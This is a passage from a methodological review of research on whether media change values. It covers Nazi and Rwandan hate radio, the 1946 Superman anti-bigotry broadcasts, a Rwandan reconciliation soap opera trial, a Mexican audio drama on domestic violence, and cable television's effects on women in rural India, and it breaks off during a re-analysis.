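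These tests also do not measure values, which is a harder problem. A skilled interrogator could score well on the eyes test. Chang also cites research in which people who understood others' minds or felt concern for them were more sensitive to injustice, but people who shared others' emotions more strongly were not. Sobbing over Clarissa looks most like sharing an emotion, so the most vivid evidence in Hunt's book may concern the kind of empathy least connected to justice.

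### Measuring values in old books

Large surveys of values began only in the 1970s, as *Using portraits to quantify the changes of generalized social trust* points out, so researchers have to infer earlier values from what people left behind. Many books survive, and computers can now count the words in them. *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress* (Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900 to test the economic historian Joel Mokyr's theory that a new belief in using science to improve human life helped bring about the Industrial Revolution.

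Almelhem and colleagues described the method in a 2024 draft. They used a program that ignores word order and finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same books. It found 60 such groups, or topics, which the researchers used to score how far each book used the language of science, religion or political economy. They scored belief in progress by counting words on a list compiled from dictionaries and thesauruses. For industry, they used the indexes of a Victorian handbook of machinery.

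In the published version, the languages of science and religion began to separate in the mid-eighteenth century. Books that mixed science with political economy became more progress-oriented during the Enlightenment, and books with more industrial vocabulary did so starting in the eighteenth century. The draft, based on 173,031 works, dated the split between science and religion to the late seventeenth century and the industrial change to the seventeenth. The direction of these trends is therefore better established than their dates, which matters when matching them to a particular invention or book. In the draft, purely scientific writing stayed largely neutral about progress.

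The content of printed books can change even if nobody's values do. Suppose printers issue 80 sermons and 20 engineering manuals in one decade, and 10% of the sermons and 60% of the manuals praise progress. Then 20 of the 100 books praise progress. If printers later issue 50 of each, 35 do, although neither genre has changed. Almelhem and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing books with similar language, but they acknowledge that different people may have taken up writing and that authors switched from Latin to English. If a scholar who had always believed in progress made that switch, the belief would look new in the English record. Old books also survive unevenly, and the digital library they used has relatively few religious works, partly because it holds few sermons and other short-lived publications.

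Even a perfect record of print would be better evidence about authors and publishers than about readers, because people buy books they disagree with or buy them for the plot. *Reproductive Strategies and Romantic Love in Early Modern Europe*, a study of 847 plays from 1550 to 1800, explicitly assumes that tenderness in fiction reflects the psychology of the audience. It cites evidence that people who like romantic fiction today hold more romantic beliefs, but they may well choose stories that suit the values they already have. If eighteenth-century readers did the same, best-selling novels are a fair guide to their values, but the popularity of *Julie* would be a result of the change in values that Hunt uses it to explain.

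Some evidence suggests that sympathy for others began to grow before these novels appeared. *How to Develop Reliable Instruments to Measure the Cultural Evolution of Preferences* describes work by Martins and Baumard, who found that plays expressed more concern for others in the years before both the English and the French revolutions, and that living standards predicted the rise. The English revolution came a century before *Pamela*. Novels are therefore more likely to have strengthened a growing sympathy than to have created it, and nobody knows by how much. The campaign against torture remains the clearest change in moral attitudes, but it does not show that magistrates felt more sympathy for the victims, since those who had merely learned that civilised people no longer approved of torture would also have voted to abolish it.

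## Radio and prejudice: Germany before 1945 and the Superman broadcasts of 1946

There is better evidence about the effects of radio than about those of novels, because governments were publishing detailed election returns by the 1930s and pollsters later interviewed some people who had listened as children. Most research on radio and prejudice concerns broadcasts that spread hatred, in places including Germany, Croatia and Rwanda. One of the few studies of broadcasts that opposed prejudice examines an American children's serial about Superman.

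### The Nazi vote and the radio signal

In the last years of the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, the government used radio to broadcast pro-government political news. Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and the Nazis used radio in their campaign for the election of 5 March, the last in which other parties competed. The political content of broadcasts had reversed within weeks, but the transmitters were in the same places.

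Distance and terrain weaken radio signals, so places with similar politics could have different reception. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) used signal strength to compare areas with better and worse reception. While radio carried pro-government news, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with access to it. The effect reversed in the campaign of early 1933, when radio increased the Nazi vote.

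This reversal makes the result more convincing than most comparisons between places. If areas with good reception were richer or more urban, that could explain why the Nazis did worse there in one period, but not why they did better there in the next. Nazi violence against opponents increased in early 1933, but that would explain the reversal only if the violence was worse where reception was better.

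The reversal also suggests that radio was changing political opinions, which are less lasting than values. A voter who had always wanted order could have concluded from the earlier broadcasts that the republic would provide it, and from the later ones that Hitler would.

Once the Nazis were in power, radio helped them recruit party members. It also incited antisemitic acts and led ordinary Germans to denounce more Jews to the authorities. Adena and colleagues found that these broadcasts worked best in places where antisemitism had historically been strong and backfired where it had been weak. A national average would partly hide both effects.

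The pattern fits better with a change in perceived norms than with radio creating hatred in people who felt none. People who already disliked Jews could learn from the radio that the authorities would welcome a denunciation and that making one carried little risk. If radio had created new hatred, its effect should have been largest where antisemitism was weak.

### Children who grew up under the Nazis

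In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for lasting effects using a national survey from 1996 and 2006. It included seven questions about Jews, such as whether they should have equal rights and how the respondent would feel about a Jew marrying into the family. The sample included 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities, all with German parents and grandparents. Respondents counted as "committed" antisemites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale to each of three questions, including whether Jews were partly responsible for their own persecution.

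About 4% of all respondents met this definition, but about 10% of those born in the 1930s did. Among people not born in that decade, 3.6% were committed antisemites. After adjustment for education, sex, views of the economy and other characteristics, the rate for those born in the 1930s was 5.8 percentage points higher. Part of this gap exists because people born after the war are generally less antisemitic. When Voigtländer and Voth compared the 1930s group only with others born before 1950, the gap was 3.9 points.

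People born in the 1920s spent more of their youth under the regime, so the effect on them should be at least as large. Their average answers were more hostile than other Germans', but only the women among them were more often committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth think that many of the most fanatical young men died in the war because they volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had especially high casualties. As evidence, they show that fewer men born in the 1920s survived to enter the survey in places with a record of antisemitic violence.

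The prejudice of earlier generations mattered here too. From the 1890s, parties with a purely anti-Jewish programme ran for the German parliament, and in some districts they won over 40% of the vote. In a town where these parties had won no votes, being born in the 1930s raised the chance of being a committed antisemite by 4.3 percentage points. Each additional 10 percentage points of their vote share added about 4 points to that effect. This regional pattern helps to rule out other explanations, such as the bombing and defeat that the 1930s generation lived through as children. There is no obvious reason why those experiences should have produced more antisemites in the towns that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914.

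It remains unclear which influences made these children antisemitic. They had Nazi lessons at school and were later obliged to join the Hitler Youth, where 45 of the training handbook's 105 pages covered racial ideology. Films and radio carried the same message. Schools and youth organisations reached children everywhere, while the number of radios varied from town to town. Voigtländer and Voth therefore tested whether antisemitism increased more in towns with more radio subscribers per person. They found no larger increase in those towns, or in towns with more cinema seats or Nazi party members. The estimates were close to zero and fairly precise, so they conclude that school and the youth organisations were mainly responsible.

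That conclusion was reached by elimination, because the school system was the same everywhere and there was nothing to compare it with. The test of radio is also weaker than it looks, because the survey recorded where people lived in 1996 or 2006. Many had moved since childhood, which would blur any link with local radio. If most children heard Nazi broadcasts somewhere, the number of subscribers would also be a poor measure of who was exposed. The Hitler Youth cannot explain everything either, because children joined at ten and those born after 1935 were too young. A child born in 1939 had barely started school when the war ended. Voigtländer and Voth point to memoirs of nationalist teaching at the age of five or six, and to studies showing that even preschool children favour their own group.

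These results are compatible with the evidence that radio influenced the vote. Adena and colleagues measured what people, mostly adults, did in the 1930s, while Voigtländer and Voth measured the attitudes, about 60 years later, of people who had been children at the time. Radio could have won votes and encouraged denunciations without having a lasting effect on the next generation's attitudes.

### Superman against the Klan

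*The Adventures of Superman* was one of the most popular children's programmes on American radio in the 1940s. The Mutual Broadcasting System, one of the four main commercial networks, aired it in the late afternoon, and the Kellogg Company sponsored it. Until 1946 Superman mostly fought mad scientists and supernatural menaces. On 15 April that year the producers abruptly switched to stories about bigotry, which newspapers called "Operation Intolerance".

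In the first story, a hate group tried to stop a community centre for children of every race and religion from opening. In June, Superman fought a thinly disguised Ku Klux Klan, the white supremacist organisation, in a story that used material from an activist who had helped to infiltrate it. Later he defeated a politician who wanted to reserve jobs for white Protestants born in America, and a secret society plotting to remove foreigners from a school basketball team.

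Armand, Atwell and colleagues, in *Broadcasting Equality*, counted words related to tolerance and intolerance in the scripts of 1,019 episodes and found that the share of such words roughly tripled in the following year. The Superman series aired for 65 hours that year, including 18 hours on the four main stories. About 4.5 million young people listened, or some 42% of those aged 3 to 17 who could receive it.

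To find out who could receive the Superman broadcasts, the researchers digitised the details of all 986 radio antennas in the country and modelled the signal of each station that carried them. AM radio, then the standard system, bends over hills, and its range depends partly on how well the soil conducts electromagnetic waves. The researchers compared counties by the share of people who could actually receive the signal, after adjusting for the share who could have received it if nothing had weakened it. Engineers could not model AM coverage accurately until 1958, so stations could hardly have chosen their sites based on where the signal would be weakened.

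The second comparison is between age groups. It is like the earlier comparison of births in two valleys, but uses generations instead of years. The estimated effect of the broadcasts is the gap between people who were children in 1946 and older people in counties with a signal, minus the same gap in counties without one. Subtracting removes any difference between counties that affected all ages equally.

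The outcome data come from a national survey of voting-age Americans, repeated between 1964 and 1980, when the youngest listeners were in their twenties and thirties.

| Outcome among people who were children in 1946 | Estimated effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Support for civil rights | +0.17 |
| Having friends of another race | +0.19 |
| Approval of protests and demonstrations | +0.25 to +0.30 |
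| Favourable feelings towards the police | −0.29 |
| Favourable feelings towards the military | −0.17 |
| Liberal rather than conservative views | +0.27 |
| Favourable feelings towards Republicans | −0.18 |

An effect of 0.17 means the average exposed person supported civil rights more than about 57% of the comparison group did. Armand and colleagues equate this with the difference in support between people born 25 years apart. The measure combined feelings about Black Americans and civil rights leaders with views on policies such as integrated schools.

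Behaviour changed as well. Counties fully covered by the signal had 3.5 more interracial marriages per 1,000 than counties without it, a large difference given a rate of about 16.5 per 1,000 in the whole census sample. In the Deep South, candidates who supported segregation won 4.9 percentage points less of the vote in exposed counties. Exposed counties were 7.5 percentage points less likely to have an active Klan chapter after 1946, and 6.6 points more likely to have a branch of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, the main civil rights organisation.

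These figures are harder than the survey answers to attribute to children's values, because they come from comparing counties over time without also comparing age groups. Seven-year-olds could not vote or close a Klan chapter in 1947, so any early effect must have come through parents or older listeners.

### Was it Superman?

The researchers found no similar change in other youth programmes in 1946, so a general turn towards tolerance in children's radio is unlikely to explain the result. In *Media Narratives and the Rise of Civil Rights*, Musillo describes the newest version of the study, in which the team also checked exposure against historical records of who listened.

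The survey recorded where respondents lived as adults, so the main analysis includes only those still in the state where they grew up and assumes that they had also stayed in the same county. As a further check, the researchers looked at people who had left their home state and found no effect. If life in these counties in the 1960s had made that generation more liberal, newcomers of the same age should have become more liberal too. The influence therefore probably dates from childhood, although it may have been something other than Superman.

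The size of the effect is one reason for doubt. If only 42% of the children within reach listened, and nobody else was affected, the effect on each listener would have been 0.17 / 0.42, or about 0.4 standard deviations. That is nearly twice the average effect of reading fiction in the experiments Chang reviewed. Psychologists often test people right after they read, whereas these listeners answered 18 to 34 years later. Children may have passed the message on at school, which would make the effect per listener smaller but still remarkable for a programme that began to lose its focus on tolerance after a year.

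It is also odd that feelings towards the police changed more than support for civil rights did, since Superman was a patriotic hero and the stories were about bigotry. Armand and colleagues attribute this to the listeners' later sympathy for the civil rights movement, which organised mass protests and came to oppose the Vietnam War. If they are right, the children had learned to value equality and applied that value to matters the programme never mentioned, as we would expect of people with a new value. But the same pattern would appear if young people in the places identified from the maps were becoming more left-wing for other reasons.

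Soil could be one such reason, because it influenced both the reach of AM radio and where southern planters had grown cotton with slave labour, and therefore the history of race relations in a county. The comparison between age groups removes this problem only if that history affected young and old equally. Children in exposed counties may also have heard more of the network's other programmes, and they could have been more impressionable than their parents whatever the programme.

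Even if the Superman broadcasts were the cause, they appealed to self-interest as well as fairness. *It's a Bird, It's a Plane, It's Superman!* (2024), an earlier version of the study with the same main estimates, opens with a speech from September 1946 in which Superman warns prejudiced children that "you'll wind up missing some very fine friendships". Stigler and Becker would call that information about what prejudiced children lose. A child who believed it could have made Black friends for the sake of friendship, without coming to care more about equality.

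### Are children easier to change?

Both studies of childhood exposure found differences decades later, which most media research cannot show. Ronald Inglehart's view that people form their values in youth predicts such lasting differences. It also predicts that the same message would have had less lasting influence on adults, but there is little evidence on this.

The American study uses older people as its comparison group. Few of them would have followed a children's serial, so we can't infer from their lack of change how open adults are to such stories. German adults did hear Nazi propaganda for twelve years, and those born in the 1910s were less often committed antisemites in the later survey than those born in the 1930s. But the youngest of the 1910s group were 76 by 1996, and the survivors may not be typical of their generation.

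Neither study identifies the age at which children are most open to influence. The German effect appears in people who were between 6 and 25 when the war ended, and the American programme's audience ranged from small children to young adults.

Decades later, both studies mainly measured attitudes to particular groups and policies, not how people ranked their values. The German attitudes may even have persisted in later generations. In towns where the 1930s generation had an unusually high number of committed antisemites, Voigtländer and Voth also found more antisemitism among people born after 1975, who had never attended a Nazi school or heard a Nazi broadcast.

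## Radio drama and hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994, presenters on a Rwandan radio station urged listeners to exterminate the country's Tutsi minority. Ten years later, Rwandan radio broadcast a soap opera meant to help survivors and killers live side by side again. Researchers tested the soap opera in a randomised trial. They could study the hate broadcasts only by comparing places with good and bad reception, as they had done for Nazi radio.

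### RTLM and the genocide of 1994

Hutus, who made up a large majority of Rwandans, had dominated the government since independence in 1962. In 1990 a rebel army of Tutsi exiles invaded from Uganda. Hutu hardliners then founded Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which went on air in July 1993 and quickly became Rwanda's most popular station. It broadcast pop music, phone-in shows and gossip along with hostile talk about Tutsis. In April 1994 attackers shot down the Hutu president's plane, killing him. Extremists seized power, and soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed at least 500,000 Tutsis before the rebels won in July. RTLM's presenters called Tutsis cockroaches, told Hutus that they must kill or be killed, and sometimes announced where to find particular victims.

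Rwanda is so hilly that one village could receive RTLM while the next could not. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used maps and transmitter data to calculate how much of each village had a signal. He then compared 1,065 villages with others in the same commune, adjusting for altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on whether a hill happened to block the signal. He measured participation in the genocide by counting the people local courts later prosecuted for violence in each village.

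Where RTLM coverage was one standard deviation higher, 12 to 13% more people faced prosecution. Reception of Radio Rwanda, a government station whose broadcasts were much less extreme, made no difference, so the effect probably came from what RTLM broadcast rather than from access to radio.

RTLM also increased militia violence in villages that could not receive it. Prosecutions for militia violence were about 48% higher where the share of people within 10 kilometres who had a signal was one standard deviation higher. Violence by civilians outside the militias did not spread this way. In total, Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, or 10% of those prosecuted (29% of the militia members and 6.5% of the other civilians). Most of the effect on militias came through neighbouring villages. This spillover is the least certain part of the estimate, and the lower end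 of its 95% confidence interval is about a quarter of the central figure.

The political scientist Scott Straus, whom Yanagizawa-Drott quotes, interviewed over 200 perpetrators. Most said that radio was not the main reason they joined the attacks. Local leaders and tough young men had gone around their communities recruiting others. This testimony is somewhat credible, since a killer looking for an excuse could have blamed the radio. But it is compatible with the estimates, because Straus also concluded that the broadcasts spurred on some hardliners, and men recruited by those hardliners could truthfully say that radio had not persuaded them.

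Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that people who could receive RTLM did not necessarily listen to it. Adena and colleagues could check German reception against radio subscriptions, but there are no comparable figures for RTLM's audience. In 1991 only about a third of households in the areas studied owned a radio. The signal was also poor, covering just 10% of the median village and at least half the area of only 104 of the 1,065 villages. Danning found that adding reception to the statistical model did not improve its predictions of violence in villages that were not used to fit it.

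These objections make the exact figure of 10% doubtful, but they do not show that RTLM had no effect. RTLM could have caused a tenth of the violence and still added little to predictions of it, because villages differed in many other ways. Random errors in measuring who listened would usually make the effect look smaller than it was. Danning also notes that militia members may have travelled to nearby villages to hunt people whom RTLM had named, and that courts there would then have prosecuted the militia members. If so, some of the spillover came from killers moving between villages rather than from RTLM persuading people in the nearby villages.

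More violence does not show that RTLM changed people's values. Listeners learned that the government would not punish killing or looting, and that it might treat Hutus who refused to take part as accomplices of the enemy. Soldiers and militias did kill thousands of moderate Hutus. One killer recalled that looting paid better than farming. The broadcasts also had less effect on ordinary civilians where Tutsis made up more of the population, perhaps because attacking them looked riskier there. This evidence fits people weighing risks and rewards better than it fits a new hatred, although the dehumanising language may have created hatred too.

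### A year of listening to a soap opera

The radio drama *Musekeweya* (*New Dawn*) began in 2004. La Benevolencija, a non-governmental organisation, produced it, and Rwandans wrote the scripts. In the story, two villages turn to violence over scarce land and government favours. The villages stand for Hutus and Tutsis, whom the writers could not name because the government restricted public discussion of ethnicity. A young man and woman from opposite sides fall in love, defy the leaders who want war and start a youth movement for peace. Other characters explain how violence develops and how people recover from trauma.

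*Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) tested the programme in 12 communities. Eight were general communities, two were made up of genocide survivors, and two of Twa, a small ethnic minority. Paluck paired similar communities and randomly chose one from each pair to hear *New Dawn*. The other heard *Urunana*, a soap opera about reproductive health and AIDS. Forty adults from each community took part, 480 in all.

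Every month for a year, research assistants brought a portable stereo, played four 20-minute episodes and listened with the group over drinks. Participants cried out when a character was beaten and called encouragement to the unhappy lovers. Both sets of groups were equally attentive and talked roughly as often, so the main difference between them was the programme they heard. *New Dawn* was also on national radio, so Paluck asked the health groups not to listen to it for the year and promised them recordings afterwards. If some listened anyway, the experiment would understate the programme's effect.

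At the end of the year, interviewers read statements aloud to each participant, who pointed to one of four circles of different sizes to show how much they agreed. Paluck classified some statements as personal beliefs and others as social norms.

| Statement, in short | Paluck's label | Significant change among *New Dawn* listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Mass violence grows out of small acts | Belief | None |
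| Mass violence comes suddenly | Belief | None |
| Bystanders to evil are also responsible | Belief | None |
| Marriage between groups contributes to peace | Belief | None |
| Traumatised people are crazy | Belief | None |
| Perpetrators can be traumatised too | Belief | None |
| Recovery from trauma is possible | Belief | Less agreement |
| I tell my children to marry within our group | Norm | Less agreement |
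| It is naive to trust | Norm | Less agreement |
| There is mistrust in my community | Norm | None |
| We should keep quiet when we disagree | Norm | Less agreement |
| I should never talk about my painful experiences | Norm | Less agreement |

Listeners' views on recovery from trauma changed in the opposite direction from what the writers wanted. In group discussions, *New Dawn* listeners were also more likely to blame violence on "evil people", an idea the programme had tried to refute. The changes in norms were all in the intended direction. For a person with a 50% chance of advising their children to marry within the group, hearing *New Dawn* lowered that chance to about 40%. Listeners also reported slightly more empathy for prisoners, survivors, poor people and political leaders.

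### Sharing one stereo

Interview answers committed people to nothing, so Paluck also observed them making a decision about something valuable. At a farewell party, the researchers gave each community one portable stereo and a set of tapes. They suggested that people decide how to share the stereo and pay for batteries, then sat down. Two researchers quietly wrote down the discussion, which participants believed was off the record.

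In the health groups, someone typically proposed handing the stereo to the local authority, and everyone agreed. In the *New Dawn* groups, others often objected that the group could look after it together or elect someone to do so. Across the six pairs, the *New Dawn* groups raised seven dissenting opinions and made seven comments about the group's ability to cooperate, while the health groups made one of each.

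These numbers are small, but when the two kinds of comment are added together, the *New Dawn* group was ahead in all six pairs. If the programme had no effect and either group in a pair was equally likely to be ahead, the chance of this would be (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. That is close to the p-value of 0.02 that Paluck reports for the two measures together.

The interview results are weaker than they look, because Paluck randomised 12 groups rather than 480 individuals. If one talkative participant persuaded the other 39 in a group to speak their minds, their answers would not be 40 independent pieces of evidence that the programme worked. Paluck adjusted for this and found that answers within communities were not much alike, but the standard adjustment is unreliable with so few groups. The results on trust and on discussing trauma were also only just significant, with p-values of 0.04, and would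 not be significant after correcting for the number of questions asked.

### Did norms change while beliefs stayed the same?

The experiment's questions do not separate conduct from values neatly enough to show that media can change one without the other, though a common reading of the results would suggest this. Paluck concluded that the programme changed perceived norms and behaviour but had little effect on personal beliefs. J-PAL's *Using Media to Change Norms and Behaviors in Post-Genocide Rwanda*, a summary by a research network that promotes randomised trials, also reports little effect on beliefs and attitudes.

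Most of the "belief" statements were factual claims, such as that violence builds up slowly. Participants had lived through a genocide and could judge these claims from experience. One recalled that the violence "fell upon us like a sudden rain". A soap opera's failure to change that person's mind is weak evidence about whether it could change their values. Some answers also had hardly any room to improve. In the health groups, agreement that intermarriage brings peace already averaged 3.65 out of 4. Only the statement on bystanders was plainly a moral judgement, and answers to it did not change.

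Several "norm" statements were about what the participants themselves did or thought right. A woman who says that people should speak up when they disagree may be stating her own conviction, not what she thinks her neighbours approve of. The programme had no effect on responses to the statement about mistrust in the community, which most clearly described other people's conduct. The results could therefore mean that personal views about right conduct changed while factual beliefs stayed the same.

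Ervin Staub and Laurie Pearlman, psychologists who had worked on the programme, questioned whether these statements measured norms. Paluck replied in *What's in a Norm?* (2009) that the answers correlated with people's perceptions of public opinion and with public but not private behaviour. That is good evidence that the answers reflected perceived norms, but they could also have reflected personal convictions, because people often think their neighbours agree with them, and someone with a new conviction may express it first in public.

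The experiment also does not show how long the changes lasted, because Paluck measured them at the end of the year of listening. A later study, *Priming effects of a reconciliation radio drama on historical perspective taking*, played a recorded questionnaire to 842 Rwandans in the voice of either a main character or an unknown actor. Those who heard the character expressed less mistrust of the other group and were more willing to consider its view of history. This shows that a reminder of the drama could affect answers in the moment, but it does not show a lasting change.

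### Saying in public what people already thought

Paluck and Green's *Deference, Dissent, and Dispute Resolution* reports more results from the same project and adds two prisons that held people implicated in the genocide, for a total of 14 sites and 556 people. It focuses on obedience, which many observers had blamed for the speed of the killing. Characters in *New Dawn* openly disagreed with authorities or peers in 56% of episodes, while those in the health drama never did.

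*New Dawn* listeners were more likely to say that they should voice disagreement. Someone with a 30% chance of strongly agreeing with this in a health group would have had about a 40% chance in a *New Dawn* group. This result is more reliable than the other interview results because it held when Paluck and Green treated each site as a single observation.

The best evidence for a change in norms comes from comparing private and public answers. In private, 80% of participants agreed that there was mistrust in their community, with no difference between the two programmes. Saying so publicly went against the government's message of unity. In group discussions outside the survivor communities, over 60% of the health groups' comments denied that there was mistrust, compared with under 20% of the *New Dawn* groups' comments. *New Dawn* had apparently made people more willing to say publicly what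 most of them already thought.

The effect was weaker where speaking out was dangerous. In the north-west, where the government watched closely for Hutu extremists, neither group objected during the discussion about the stereo. *New Dawn* listeners there still talked more openly about mistrust and cooperation.

Paluck and Green also asked groups to act out the end of a scene in which hungry refugees approach their village. Every group let the refugees in. In the health groups, 16 of 21 comments on how to provide for them involved asking the government or aid organisations for help, whereas *New Dawn* groups mostly offered to share what they had. This suggests that the *New Dawn* groups felt more local responsibility, though they were acting and did not have to give away any food.

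The programme did not make people more willing to greet members of another group, share beer or work with them, or let a child marry one. This casts some doubt on the earlier result about advising children whom to marry, because the two questions are similar. It also suggests that participants were not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since tolerance was the drama's most obvious lesson. The effects were similar for younger and older adults. If the programme had changed values, we would expect larger changes among the young under Inglehart's theory.

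### Knowing that others are listening

Both sets of participants in Paluck's experiment listened in groups, so it cannot show whether the programme would have worked on people listening alone. Hearing something together creates common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose that 100 villagers all disapprove of wife-beating, but each will object openly only if they expect at least half the village to support them. If each reads a leaflet against wife-beating in private, nothing changes. If they all hear the message in the village square and see their neighbours nod, they may start objecting without having changed their minds.

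In *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, Arias (2019) tried to separate this from private persuasion. In 2013 he tested a 57-minute audio drama about a husband who becomes violent, in San Bartolomé Quialana, a Mexican town of about 2,500 people. The town hall broadcast it over a loudspeaker, but slopes blocked the sound from reaching some households. Within the loudspeaker's reach, Arias randomly invited some households to listen together in a cafeteria. Outside it, he randomly chose households to hear the drama at home on a CD, and researchers avoided mentioning that others were hearing it too. He surveyed 340 people over the next few days.

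| Difference from people given no drama, after adjustment | CD at home | Loudspeaker only | Invited to the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the community sees violence against women as a serious problem (standard deviations) | −0.14 | +0.43 | +0.63 |
| Would teach a child that men and women share chores (percentage points) | −6 | +3 | +9 |
| Would step in or call the police if a neighbour beat his wife (percentage points) | −4 | +10 | +14 |
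| Signed a petition for a women's support group (percentage points) | −3 | +1 | +16 |

The CD had no statistically significant effects. The loudspeaker and the meeting both made people think that their neighbours took violence more seriously, and the meeting also made them more likely to sign the petition. But people within reach of the loudspeaker also became somewhat more pessimistic about whether the next generation of men would be less violent, perhaps because they had learned how common the violence was.

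Arias concludes that media influence norms mainly through social effects and not by persuading individuals. The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because he made randomised comparisons only within each area, and people were not randomly assigned to live within reach of the loudspeaker. Arias found the two areas similar in many ways, but they may have differed in attitudes he did not measure. Only 59 people in the CD households answered the survey, too few to rule out a modest effect of private listening. Within the loudspeaker's reach, signing the petition was the only outcome that clearly differed between people invited to the meeting and those not invited.

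That difference of about 15 points is also surprisingly large, because only a quarter of the invited households attended. If attending caused the whole difference, it would have raised signing among those who attended by 60 points (15 / 0.25). Arias argues that people learned from the invitation itself that others would be listening, which would make the result more plausible. But an invitation to an event about violence against women could also have made people feel they ought to sign.

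Common knowledge may also have mattered in the genocide. In the 2012 working paper of *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott modelled radio as both a source of persuasion and a way to coordinate violence. A man might join a militia only if he expected many others to join, and hearing the call on a station his neighbours also followed would give him reason to expect it. The published study found that militia violence hardly rose at low levels of radio coverage but rose sharply once the signal reached a large share of a village. Coordination would produce this pattern, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a steadier increase.

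## Cable television and women's status in rural India

Unlike the Rwandan and Mexican audio dramas, the serials that cable television brought to Indian villages around 2000 were not written to change their audience. Until the early 1990s Indians could watch only the state broadcaster, which showed mostly government news and programmes about economic development. Then satellite channels arrived, and small entrepreneurs bought dishes and charged nearby homes to connect to them. One of the most popular serials, *Kyunki Saas Bhi Kabhi Bahu Thi* ("Because a Mother-in-Law Was Once a ..."), followed a rich industrial family in Mumbai. Many women in serials like this one had jobs, controlled money and had fewer children than village women did.

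### Comparing each woman with herself

In *The Power of TV*, the economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster used a survey of 2,700 households in 180 villages and city neighbourhoods across Delhi and four states. Interviewers visited in 2001, 2002 and 2003 and questioned every woman aged 15 or over. Cable had reached 65 of these places by the first visit, and 94 did not get it during the study. The results depend on the other 21, 10 of which got cable by 2002 and 11 more by 2003. In these villages the share of people who watched television at least once a week rose by about 40 percentage points, to between 80 and 90%.

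Comparing places with and without cable would have been misleading. Women in places with cable accepted wife-beating in more situations, mainly because cable was widespread in Tamil Nadu, a southern state where such acceptance was unusually high. Jensen and Oster therefore estimated

answer = β × cable + γ + δ + error

where γ is a constant for each woman and δ a constant for each year. The first removes everything about her that stays the same, such as her upbringing, and the second removes changes common to all villages. What remains, β, is how much more women's answers changed when their village got cable.

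| Outcome | Kind of measure | Change with cable | Survey average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations, out of six, in which a husband may beat his wife | Attitude | −0.19 | 1.61 |
| Wants her next child to be a boy | Attitude | −12 points | 55% |
| Autonomy (decisions, permission to go out, own money) | Reported behaviour | +0.19 standard deviations | – |
| New children and pregnancies per woman per year | Reported behaviour | −0.09 | 0.14 |
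| Girls aged 6 to 14 in school | Reported behaviour | +3.5 points | 68% |

Boys' enrolment hardly changed, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that cable affected girls and boys differently. None of the figures in the table come from administrative records. Jensen and Oster added school records from Tamil Nadu to the version they published in 2009.

"The Power of TV: Cable Television and Women's Status in India" describes some of these effects as equivalent to about five years of education. Each extra year of schooling was associated with 0.0335 standard deviations more autonomy, so cable's effect of 0.19 standard deviations was equivalent to between five and six years of schooling. The same calculation gives about four years for attitudes to wife beating and for son preference.

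This comparison is less reliable than it seems, because women with more schooling also differ in income, age and where they live. After adjustment for such differences, a year of schooling was associated with only 0.015 standard deviations more autonomy, which would make cable equivalent to 12 years of schooling. For attitudes to wife-beating, cable would be equivalent to three years.

Cable might also have gone to villages where attitudes were already changing. Jensen and Oster found little sign of this. In the villages that got cable by 2003, women's answers hardly changed between 2001 and 2002. Five villages got cable within three months after a survey, so local demand for it must already have existed when the survey was done. In those villages, women's status had, if anything, worsened slightly before cable arrived. But there were only three annual surveys, so these comparisons cover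 a very short period.

The estimated fall in births is implausibly large. Among women aged 35 or under, the yearly number of new children and pregnancies per woman fell by 0.14, from an average of 0.21. Villages had had cable for only six or seven months on average when the interviewers returned, so it could have affected only about half of that year's conceptions. Even if it had prevented all of those, the fall would have been about 0.11. The estimate also depends on just 11 villages, the ones that got cable between the survey's only two yearly readings of births. A fall half as large would still fit the data. Women were no less likely to say they wanted more children, so they may have been delaying births rather than planning smaller families.

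### What women tell an interviewer

Jensen and Oster worried that women had merely learned from cable what an interviewer wants to hear. Suppose that 60 of 100 women think a husband may beat a wife who neglects the children. If ten of those 60 learn from serials that city people find this shocking, and the interviewer seems like a city person, only 50 will admit to it, although nobody has changed her mind. Comparing each woman's answers over time corrects for a lasting tendency to give polite answers, but not for a change in her idea of which answer is polite.

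They replied that births and school enrolment are harder to misreport, since a baby is visible in the house and enrolment comes from a list of household members. They added that reported births did not fall among women over 35, as they might have if viewers had simply learned to report fewer children. That check is weak because these women had only about 0.01 children a year, so there were very few births to leave out.

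A real fall in births would show that some behaviour changed, but not that women answered questions about wife-beating sincerely. Their answers about specific reasons for beating are slightly better evidence of sincerity. Acceptance of beating a wife who cooks badly fell by 7.5 percentage points, and of beating one who neglects the children by about 5 points. Acceptance of beating a wife who is unfaithful or goes out without telling her husband did not fall. Women who only wanted to seem modern would probably have rejected all these reasons, though they might have learned which ones sound most backward and rejected only those.

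Jensen and Oster added that a change in what women consider the correct answer could itself be progress, because it may have to come before a change in behavior. But that would be a change in the norm women perceive, and their own view of wife-beating might not have changed.

### The re-analysis

Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2014), in *TV, female empowerment and demographic change in rural India*, reran the published analysis with data and code from Jensen and Oster. They reproduced most of the results exactly, but the answers to one question looked odd. About 80% of women in Tamil Nadu had apparently said that a husband may beat his wife if her family fails to provide expected money or jewellery, compared with only 3% in a large national survey.

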